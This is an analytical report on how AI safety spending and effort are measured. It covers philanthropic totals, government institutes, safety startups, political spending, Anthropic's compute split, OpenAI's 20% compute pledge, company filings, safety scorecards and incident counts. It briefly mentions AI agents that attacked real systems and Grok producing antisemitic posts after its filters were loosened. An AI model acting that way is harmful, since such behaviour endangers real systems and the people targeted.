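| Five companies, planned capital spending on AI | $178–320 billion | $486–877 million | 4–7 hours |
| Five companies, all planned capital spending | $355–400 billion | $973 million–$1.1 billion | About 3 hours |

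Not all of these companies are frontier labs. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent much of their computing power to customers, and a data centre built in 2025 will serve those customers for years. Comparing spending on data centres with one year of nonprofit salaries shows how big the industry is, but very little about how researchers divide their effort between safety and capabilities.

Benaich's comparison is probably right if it includes spending on data centres and probably wrong if it covers only research. A safer claim is that the eleven organisations spend less in a year than one leading AI company spends in a week. By the DeepMind estimate, DeepMind spends that much in six days or less. If the list missed some organisations and the safety total were twice as large, DeepMind would still spend as much in less than two weeks.

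The 2022 edition compared venture and philanthropic money for AI safety with DeepMind's operating costs in 2018. The safety money was smaller. Readers could check this comparison more easily because it specified the company, the year and the type of cost. The costs were four years old by then, which probably made safety funding look larger relative to DeepMind's spending than it was.

Benaich launched the next edition on 8 October 2026 with an essay that neither repeats the $133 million comparison nor offers a new one. His later web summary of the 2025 edition also omits the comparison. The safety part of the essay is mostly about AI agents that attacked real systems and whether the companies should slow down. The essay puts the planned 2026 capital spending of four large American technology companies at about $733 billion, or $2 billion a day. The $133 million for a year of safety work equals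 about an hour and a half of that spending, but this compares budgets from one year with investment from the next.

### Government institutes

According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field's research directions, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The government funders it lists include the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, as well as Britain's research funding agency ARIA and the US National Science Foundation, which give grants to outside researchers. Grants from these two agencies could therefore appear in a count of grants, a count of government spending and the recipients' budgets.

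The latest American figure is $55 million for the 2026 fiscal year (October 2025 to September 2026). Granted AI, a company that helps people apply for grants, reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received this sum for safety evaluation and standards. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's standards agency, NIST. The $55 million may also cover other AI work at NIST, so it is best treated as an upper limit on CAISI's budget.

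Readers can easily mistake a funding request for a budget. Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) welcomed a proposed $50 million for the institute and $37 million for the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. The president was requesting these sums from Congress, which could approve less. Comparing the requested $50 million with the $55 million that reportedly arrived would misleadingly show growth of 10%.

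Federal agencies together requested $3,316.1 million for AI research and development in fiscal 2025, according to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. The institute's $50 million was equal to about 1.5% of that. This percentage isn't the safety share of federal AI research, because other agencies also pay for safety work and the institute does more than research.

The British government started earlier and with more money, announcing an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the UK AI Safety Institute. That sum was for setting up the organisation and wasn't tied to a single year, so it isn't directly comparable with CAISI's $55 million.

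Stanford HAI reports that government-backed institutes have spread to more countries, but in the 2025 launch post, Benaich described the network that links them as having "collapsed", since American officials had stopped attending its meetings. Both could be true, because one country can open an institute while another stops cooperating. Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. If a renamed institute does more work on cyberattacks and crime, its budget can grow without any increase in safety research, narrowly defined.

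### Firms that sell safety

Benaich and Hogarth's State of AI Report 2022 forecast that more than $100 million would go into dedicated alignment organisations within a year. Whether that came true depends heavily on whether Anthropic counts as one. Anthropic describes itself as a safety company but spends much of its money on making more capable models. One of its funding rounds can be many times larger than $100 million, so including it would make the forecast correct, but would also count a good deal of capabilities spending as safety funding.

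Market researchers face the same choice with smaller firms. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) is a useful example of how they make it, but not a good authority on the size of the field. It covers disclosed share sales of at least $300,000 by companies whose main business is reducing harm from AI systems. The total was about $369 million in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million from January to May 2026. New Market Pitch also sells a slide deck on this market, so it has an incentive to make the market look large and growing.

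The 2026 total includes $150 million for LMArena, which asks people to choose between two models' answers and ranks the models by the votes. Benaich uses this ranking in his 2026 essay as evidence of which company leads the frontier. The ranking mainly measures the quality of a model's answers, and Ren and colleagues found that another test of human preference closely tracked general capability. Some customers may use LMArena to avoid a model that behaves badly, but a company can improve its rank without making its model less likely to cause harm.

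Removing this one company changes much of the market report:

| January to May 2026 | As published | Without LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $439 million | $289 million |
| Median round | $30 million | $18.5 million |
| Evaluation tools | $153 million | $3 million |
| Increase on the $96 million raised in January to May 2025 | 4.6 times | 3.0 times |

The median deal is $30 million, but with only nine deals, removing LMArena lowers it by more than a third. Removing LMArena also eliminates nearly all the money in the category that New Market Pitch considers the steadiest. The publisher nonetheless cites the median as evidence that a single outlier isn't responsible for the larger rounds.

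There is a stronger case for counting Goodfire, which also raised $150 million, because it works on interpretability. But it will spend that money over several years, and on products as well as research. Recording the full amount as safety research in 2026 would repeat the error of counting a five-year pledge in one year.

New Market Pitch has published two inconsistent totals for AI safety fundraising. *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* gives $817 million across 33 deals from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. The publisher's other report gives about $1,065 million across 34 deals from January 2025 to May 2026. If both used the same list, one deal in April or May 2026 would have to account for the difference of about $248 million. The largest deal of 2026 was $150 million, so the two totals must cover different companies or deals.

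New Market Pitch's *AI Safety: where is the money now?* extends the term "AI safety" to firms that secure AI systems against attack, control what AI agents may do, or help developers monitor their software. According to the article, AI security attracts money partly because companies already have security budgets. Some of these products prevent harm, but they have to be something businesses will buy, and few businesses will pay for research on risks that fall mostly on other people.

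*A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts venture investment in safety startups at about $268 million, less than a fifth of the $1.43 billion New Market Pitch reports since January 2024. Whether venture investment is counted also affects how dominant the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, looks. If the total used to calculate its 30% to 40% share excludes venture money, adding the $1.43 billion would cut that share to about 13% to 15%, even though nonprofit researchers would be receiving no more money.

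### Election spending

Much of the money that the news described as AI safety money in 2026 went to election campaigns. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races in that year's election cycle. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research. Curi also counts Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers that had raised $11.7 million across a super PAC, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and a related nonprofit.

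This money helps candidates who favour regulation, and none of it pays for safety research. Some of those candidates may later vote for rules or for public research money, which would appear in a government budget in the year it arrives. Adding the $48 million to the eleven organisations' $133 million would raise the total by 36% without adding any research. Policy research is harder to separate from advocacy, since an organisation might study how to regulate AI and also lobby for its conclusions. McAleese's headcount includes advocacy alongside governance research, so a matching budget total would have to include some money for advocacy.

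Political money can also be counted twice. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes a nonprofit with ties to three political action committees, one for each party and one for both. If the nonprofit passes money to a committee, both could report raising the same dollars. The $80 million is also far more than the $48 million Curi reported several months later for all safety groups and donors together. Both figures can be right because a group can raise money long before it spends it. Anthropic gave $20 million of the $80 million, and someone adding up what AI companies spend on safety might include that donation even though it didn't pay for research.

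These sums can be compared with the industry's own political spending. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported that technology executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into a network that opposes the safety groups. One of the industry's groups, Leading the Future, still had more than $31 million at the end of June 2026, according to Curi. A fair comparison would use money spent by both sides over the same months, because comparing the industry's $100 million in promises with the safety groups' $48 million in spending could overstate the gap.

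## Spending and compute inside the companies

Frontier companies may well spend more on safety research than independent organisations, but they publish very little about it. Anthropic has published how it split its research compute during one week. OpenAI once promised part of its compute to a safety team, but outsiders never had a way to check whether the team received it.

### Anthropic's week in July

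In its September 2026 release, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute between 13 and 20 July.

The release also gives a figure for AI-driven research, which according to EconoTimes used about 12% of research compute that week. This isn't another safety share, because it doesn't show how much of the AI-driven work was about safety. It may overlap with the safety share, since an AI agent can run a safety experiment, so safety work and AI-driven research together used between 12% and 18% of research compute. Anthropic's index of automated research measures tasks rather than compute, so it is a separate figure.

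EconoTimes' reading of the 12% is more likely to be right. It reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and such a limit would require this measurement. If the 12% were instead safety's share of AI-driven research, that research would be twice as focused on safety as the company's research overall.

Anthropic counted work that serves both safety and capabilities as capabilities work. It also left out safeguards classifiers, the programs that check for misuse of its models. Both rules lower the safety share. Under these rules, Harbour AI's human-feedback project would add nothing to Harbour's safety share, because it made the company's assistant write better code as well as refuse more dangerous requests. The rules make the share harder to inflate, since a company can't raise it by citing the safety benefits of a product project. But Anthropic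 still decides which projects are mixed and which are purely about safety.

Outsiders don't know how much of Anthropic's research compute goes to mixed-purpose work. The 10% in the table is an assumption for illustration, and it is in addition to the 6% that Anthropic counts as safety.

| Mixed-purpose work counted as safety | Safety share of research compute | Other research for each unit of safety |
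|---|---|---|
| None (Anthropic's rule) | 6% | About 16 units |
| Half | 11% | About 8 units |
| All | 16% | About 5 units |

Total research compute is the same in every row because it already includes mixed-purpose work. The safety share nearly triples across the rows, even though the company's work is the same in each.

The assumed 10% could be too low. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, as teaching models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be honest and harmless. If this stage counted as mixed-purpose work and used 30% of research compute, which is also an assumed figure, the safety share could be anywhere from 6% to 36%.

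Excluding the classifiers may matter nearly as much. Dean and Larsen, who want companies to publish regular compute reports, give an invented example of one:

| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle chips | 7% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% |

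If all the research with little effect on capabilities is about safety, the safety share is 4% of all compute, or 5.9% of research compute. Counting the classifiers as safety research raises the second figure to 11%, so changing the definition nearly doubles the share, as it does with mixed-purpose work. It still makes sense to leave the classifiers out, because running a filter isn't research.

Anthropic warned against inferring a trend from one week's figures, because a large training run starting or stopping can change safety's share of compute without any change in safety work. For example, if a company's safety researchers use 6 units of compute a week and its other researchers use 94, the safety share is 6%. If a training run that was using 40 of those 94 units ends, the share rises to 10%. If a new run then adds 140 units, it falls to 3%. Anthropic also expects its figures to shift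 if the frontier companies agree to slow down together.

Compute measures a company's spending on chips, not its research effort. Anthropic made this point itself, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the compute share doesn't show the company's full commitment to safety.

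This is a fair point, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which reported 6%. It is most convincing if Anthropic's safety researchers already have as many chips as they can use. If they are waiting for chips, the low share partly reflects a decision by management. Anthropic could help readers tell which is the case by publishing how often it turns down or delays safety researchers' requests for compute.

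Anthropic has a good reason to measure compute, which it calls "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An auditor can count chips and the hours they run, but would find it much harder to check how researchers divide their time between safety and other work.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

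In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and pledged 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The words "to date" limited the pledge to a share of what OpenAI had secured by then, so the pledged amount would not grow as the company secured more compute.

The difference is large because OpenAI has grown so fast. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Suppose the compute it had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of computing a year. If capacity tripled every year, OpenAI would use 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units over the four years, or 4,000 in all. The table assumes that growth and compares three readings of the pledge.

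| Reading of the pledge | Compute for safety over four years | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything OpenAI uses | 800 units | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 capacity in every year | 80 units | 2% |
| 20% of one year's use of that capacity, spread over four years | 20 units | 0.5% |

The wording rules out the first reading but allows the other two. OpenAI could therefore have kept a promise that sounds like a fifth of its computing power by using 2% of it or less.

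In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its compute never came close to the pledged 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly when he left that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month, with more than three years of the pledge remaining.

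Fortune's sources were anonymous, and they may have understood the 20% differently from OpenAI's leaders. Leike complained under his own name but didn't give an amount. Together, the two accounts are good evidence that the team wanted more compute than it got. They don't establish that OpenAI broke the pledge, since it could in principle have provided most of the compute in later years.

In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. Omitting the July 2023 limit made the promise sound larger, but his wording also covered any safety work at OpenAI, while the original announcement was about aligning systems smarter than people. If "safety efforts" include safety filters, the company could get closer to 20% just by serving more customers.

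Outsiders couldn't check either version. OpenAI had not said how much compute it had secured by July 2023, so they couldn't work out what 20% of it was. It had not published a yearly schedule, a rule for deciding which projects counted, or a record of what the team used, and no auditor had access to such a record. Former staff could tell journalists whether they had felt short of chips, but their answers couldn't establish whether the company had met its target.

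OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% measure different things, so they don't show which company did more. OpenAI promised to use 20% of its total compute, as of one date, on one problem, while Anthropic estimated that it had used 6% of its research compute in one week on all its safety research. The same work is a smaller share of total compute than of research compute. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example, 5.9% of research compute is 4% of total compute.

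### What the accounts show

A company has to publish its accounts before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and the company had filed a third amendment by 17 November.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, which implies operating costs of about $17 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up $8.945 billion of those costs, or 53%. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this came from revaluing financial instruments, so the net loss is far higher than what Anthropic spent.

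EconoTimes gives no separate figures for research or safety costs. The $8.945 billion appears to cover both the chips researchers use and the chips that serve customers. American accounting rules require companies to state their total research and development costs but not to divide them by purpose, so companies don't have to tell investors how much they spend on safety.

The July compute split allows a rough guess at Anthropic's spending on safety compute. If all of the $8.945 billion had paid for research, 6% of it would be about $537 million. The real figure must be lower, because serving customers takes part of the money:

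| Assumed share of the expense that went to research | Safety compute, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 25% | $134 million |
| 50% | $268 million |
| 75% | $403 million |

Even at 25%, six months of safety compute at Anthropic would have cost about as much as the $133 million that Benaich reported for eleven independent safety organisations in all of 2025. The estimate excludes safety researchers' pay, which would raise it. But it assumes that one week in July was typical of the previous six months, and that a chip-hour costs the same for safety as for other research. It therefore only suggests that counting independent organisations misses a large part of safety spending.

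A share can mislead without an amount, because the amount can rise while the share falls. The accounts show that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense nearly quadrupled in a year, from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. There is no published safety share for 2025, but if it was 20%, for example, and then fell to 6%, spending on safety compute would still have risen by about 15%. This assumes that research took the same part of the expense in both years.

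Anthropic's future spending on safety is also unclear. The company planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. EconoTimes lists infrastructure, operating costs and staff among the possible uses of the proceeds, and any of these could support safety or capabilities.

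The filing also describes Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty to weigh that purpose doesn't require any particular amount of safety research.

A prospectus may be a poor place to look for generous claims about safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company has a reason to look generous to the public and careful with money to investors. It could define safety broadly for the public and narrowly for investors, so a figure given to either audience would need its definition beside it.

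OpenAI's accounts for 2025, made public by the press, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* attributes the accounts to reporting by the writer Ed Zitron, which the Financial Times verified.

That roughly fits a second source. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. This implies nearly $17 billion in 2025, or about half of that year's costs. The two sources give a fairly good idea of OpenAI's total compute spending, but neither separates research from serving customers, let alone safety research from capabilities research.

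Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta each report research and development in their income statements as a single cost that covers consumer products as well as AI models. Dividing DeepMind's safety spending by Alphabet's research and development costs would greatly understate the share of DeepMind's spending that goes to safety, because those costs include much work unrelated to frontier AI.

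Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes a tool that estimates how much compute five frontier developers use: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. The estimates combine research, training and inference (running finished models). Researchers can use them to compare the companies' total compute, but would need each company's own records to calculate the share used for safety research.

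Companies are also publishing less about how they train models, which makes outside estimates harder. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* finds that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training data size or training time for several of the most resource-intensive systems.

In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its second stage of training, and a lower loss means a better model. Kaplan notes that companies rarely share such data. The curves help outsiders follow progress in capabilities, but they don't show how much a company spends on safety.

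### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report covering their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't require them to report how much money, staff time or compute they devote to safety.

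A company can support disclosure of its safety practices without offering to disclose its safety budget. In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing (2026) recalls that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after opposing an earlier California bill that Lansing considers much stronger. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments need to do more.

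The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risks agree to give the people responsible for managing those risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power. The Code doesn't define how much is appropriate or require companies to publish the amount.

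The EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, receives the companies' safety frameworks and their reports on those models, so its officials may learn more about safety resources than the public does. But a company could meet its duties under SB 53 and the Code without publishing the share of its spending or compute that goes to safety.

Even so, Dean and Larsen suggest that companies report their compute in the frameworks SB 53 already requires, because the law penalises false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. They see this only as a starting point and want the reports to move to a channel with greater liability, such as financial disclosures.

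SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of Anthropic's size. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every half hour. A false statement could still harm the company if it led to bad publicity or an investor lawsuit, and Dean and Larsen expect a reporting duty to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully.

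### Outside verification

Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators from several organisations and give them about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They will monitor figures like the compute split, verify safety practices and report incidents. According to Mowshowitz, this is the only part of the wider plan for slowing AI development that the company is willing to carry out without its competitors.

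The evaluator METR has already used such access to investigate a related question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that the company has probably already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and read only the public version of the report, which omits some material.

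Outside investigators can therefore reach a different conclusion from the company. But METR looked at the speed of research. To check what share of a company's resources goes to safety, auditors would also have to decide what each project was for.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that all frontier companies should regularly report how they use their compute, with outside auditors checking the reports. The reports could break compute down into AI research, safety research and serving customers. Lifland thinks nearly any agreement to slow AI development would depend on such checks, because a company could otherwise do forbidden research on unmonitored chips, but has only medium confidence in the argument. The proposal is meant to slow capabilities research, but it would also produce verified figures for the share of compute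 used for safety research.

Dean and Larsen describe a log of computing jobs that would record who ran each job, which chips it used and for how long. People and AI systems would together sort the jobs, and an outside auditor would check the results. The company would publish a new report perhaps every two weeks, so the findings would not rely on a single week.

Each report would describe, say, 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. The company would choose them at random, giving projects that used more compute a higher chance of selection. If mislabelled capabilities work made up 10% of the compute outside that category, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If it made up 2%, the chance would be about 45%.

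A reader would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description of it. The company might also run capabilities research on outside computers that never appear in its log. Dean and Larsen consider this one of the most worrying loopholes.

Their system would probably be better at verifying a large cut in capabilities research than a small change in the safety share. In their examples, slowing AI development reduces capabilities work from 66% of all compute to 20%. An auditor could confirm a fall that large even if the 6% error they expect means 6 percentage points. But research with little effect on capabilities is only 4% of compute in their first example, so with a 6-point error an auditor couldn't tell whether the company had doubled that research or stopped it.

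## Scorecards and disclosure counts

Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders often judge them by what is easier to see. A scorecard grades a company's safety practices, and a disclosure count adds up what the company has made public. Neither measures the resources a company puts into safety. Harbour AI, the invented company, would probably raise its grades by publishing its whistleblower policy and the standing instructions it gives its assistant, without hiring anyone or running new experiments.

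### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute sorts the 37 indicators in its July 2026 index into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws | C+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmark scores, privacy, watermarks, incidents, military use | B- |
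| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published plans for identifying and managing severe risks | B- |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling far more capable AI, internal monitoring, safety research, support for outside research | D+ |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblower protection | B |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary pledges, incident reporting, lobbying | B+ |

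The outside reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise, using a written scale. In Existential Safety, an A requires a comprehensive strategy with research plans and numerical safeguards, and an F means there is no credible strategy. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains.

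Both indicators on research are in Existential Safety, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers weighted its four indicators equally, research would make up a twelfth of the overall score, and going from zero to top marks on both indicators would add about 0.36 points, little more than the step from C to C+. On the same assumption, whistleblowing would make up an eighth, because three of the four governance indicators are about it.

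### The July 2026 results

The table includes the institute's count of each company's safety papers from January 2023 to May 2026.

| Company | Grade | Score | Score in December 2025 | Existential Safety | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | D | 40 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | F | 9 |
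| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | F | 4 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | F | 0 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | New in 2026 | F | 0 |

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the list of papers up to July 2025. The institute extended it and added five companies. The list covers research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm and leaves out papers on hallucination and capabilities. There is no matching count of capabilities papers, so the list can't be used to calculate the share of papers that are about safety.

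Anthropic has the most papers but gets a D+ in Existential Safety. The reviewers found no explicit strategy for controlling very advanced AI at any of the top three companies. According to the institute, those three scored higher than the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Their low grades therefore reflect their plans and are poor evidence of how much research they do.

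The grades also depend on which research a reviewer values. One reviewer considered interpretability inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". A company could therefore double its interpretability team without getting a better grade from that reviewer.

Axios led its story on the index with the finding that the largest companies had weakened their safety commitments. Those commitments were mainly promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, and a company can break such a promise without cutting research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all weakened theirs, but between 2024 and 2025 Anthropic's safety papers rose from 11 to 20, while OpenAI's fell from 12 to 9 and DeepMind's from 11 to 9.

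### Questions about staff and money

In one survey question, the Future of Life Institute asks companies to name each team that works mainly on technical safety research, describe what the team does, and give its approximate number of technical staff in full-time equivalents, counting each person once. Volunteer headcounts lack almost exactly this information.

Only Z.ai gave a staff count, reporting "10+" full-time equivalents in its Safety Center, which works on product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects, Anthropic named four groups "and more", and Meta named its teams, but none of the three gave a staff count. The published table has no answer from Google DeepMind, and the other four companies didn't return the survey.

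The survey has no question about safety budgets or the share of compute that goes to safety. The evidence sheets include some sums for outside research. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. The sheets list a Google DeepMind fund of $5 million to $15 million a year, but the link for that figure leads to an outside grants directory, not to a Google page. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer researchers free use of their models, typically worth up to $1,000 each.

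OpenAI's survey response mentions a much larger sum, a $25 billion commitment by the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. But the money is for curing diseases as well as "AI resilience", and the response doesn't give an amount for safety research. Even an exact total of these gifts would leave out what the companies spend on their own safety teams.

### Reviewers and weights

The institute keeps individual grades confidential and doesn't publish their spread. A C in one domain could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F.

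A small disagreement between reviewers can change a company's overall letter grade. OpenAI's score from the Future of Life Institute fell by only 0.03 after the December 2025 edition, to 2.28, which is below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If four reviewers graded one of the domains and one of them had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by about 0.04 and it would have kept its C+. The institute still calls the 2.28 a C+ in its text but lists it as a C in its table.

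The order of the top four companies is much more reliable than their letter grades. In every domain, Anthropic's grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and DeepMind's is higher than Meta's, so changing the domain weights would do little to the order. The weights matter more lower in the ranking. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 points apart, and both score higher than Meta in Current Harms, so a reader who cared mainly about that domain would rank them above Meta.

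Changes between editions are harder to interpret. For July 2026 the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies had answered the previous survey. Five also answered in 2026, but xAI was no longer among them. xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, and some of that fall may reflect missing evidence rather than worse practice.

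Most of the reviewers are academics who work on AI safety or governance, and one runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest, but accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgements. A panel of product engineers might well have given more credit for working safeguards and less for plans about future systems.

### Safety benchmarks in the AI Index

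The responsible-AI chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 report lists which benchmark results developers published for seven models from 2025. One table covers nine capability benchmarks, and another covers nine benchmarks for safety and other parts of responsible AI. A tick means the developer reported a result, whether good or bad.

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, out of 9 | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported, out of 9 |
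|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

The developers reported 57% of the possible capability results and 8% of the responsible-AI results. This roughly sevenfold gap in reporting may not reflect a similar gap in the amount of work. Stanford HAI cautions that the missing results don't necessarily mean companies are ignoring responsible AI. Companies run internal tests and attack their own models to find weaknesses, but rarely report the results on a shared set of benchmarks.

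A lack of reported benchmark results doesn't show that a company did no work in that area. xAI reported no responsible AI results for Grok 4.1, but it also reported none of the nine capability benchmarks, and it had clearly worked on capabilities. Google's responsible AI column is empty too, although the Future of Life Institute lists 40 safety papers from Google DeepMind.

The count also depends on which benchmarks the table includes. Several of the responsible-AI benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier, and developers may now use others. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had introduced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health and self-harm, partly because older tests had become too easy to show differences between models. It publishes the results, but they wouldn't count in Stanford HAI's table. A developer may also have a reason to skip a particular test.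 On WMDP, the weapons-knowledge benchmark, more capable models tend to get worse safety scores.

The tables are good evidence that buyers and regulators can compare most of these models on the same mathematics and coding tests, but not on the same safety tests. Stanford HAI thinks this is partly because some qualities are hard to score the same way for every use. A fairness test designed for hiring software, for example, may not suit a medical tool.

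### Counting incidents

Stanford HAI also reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Editors review each submission and accept it if AI played a large enough part. This review keeps the quality of the records fairly high but is slow, and the database over-represents well-publicised cases and English-language news. The editors also keep adding incidents to past years, so the totals for those years change.

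The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

If there were 1,000 incidents in each year but the share that reached the database rose from 23.3% to 36.2%, the count would rise from 233 to 362 with no increase in harm. If instead the share recorded stayed the same while people used AI twice as much and each use became a fifth less likely to cause an incident, the count would rise by 60%. Total harm would increase even though each use of AI had become safer.

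The OECD runs a separate monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. It found 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Stanford HAI notes that both counts have risen sharply, which is some evidence of a real increase. But both rely on news coverage, so growing press interest in AI would also raise both counts.

A survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey depends less on news coverage. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent at affected organisations without becoming more widespread.

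Even a perfect count of harm would be a poor measure of how much safety research anyone does. In one case that Stanford HAI describes, fraudsters set up fake websites imitating a bankrupt fabric retailer. In another, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts after the company loosened its filters. More research might have helped with either, but fraudsters' use of AI can grow even in a year when a company doubles its safety research.

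### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models, with one point available for each of 100 indicators. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

Stanford HAI took this as evidence that AI companies had become less transparent. Some did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. But the two averages aren't directly comparable, because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. The team also raised the standard for several indicators, according to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The set of companies scored changed too.

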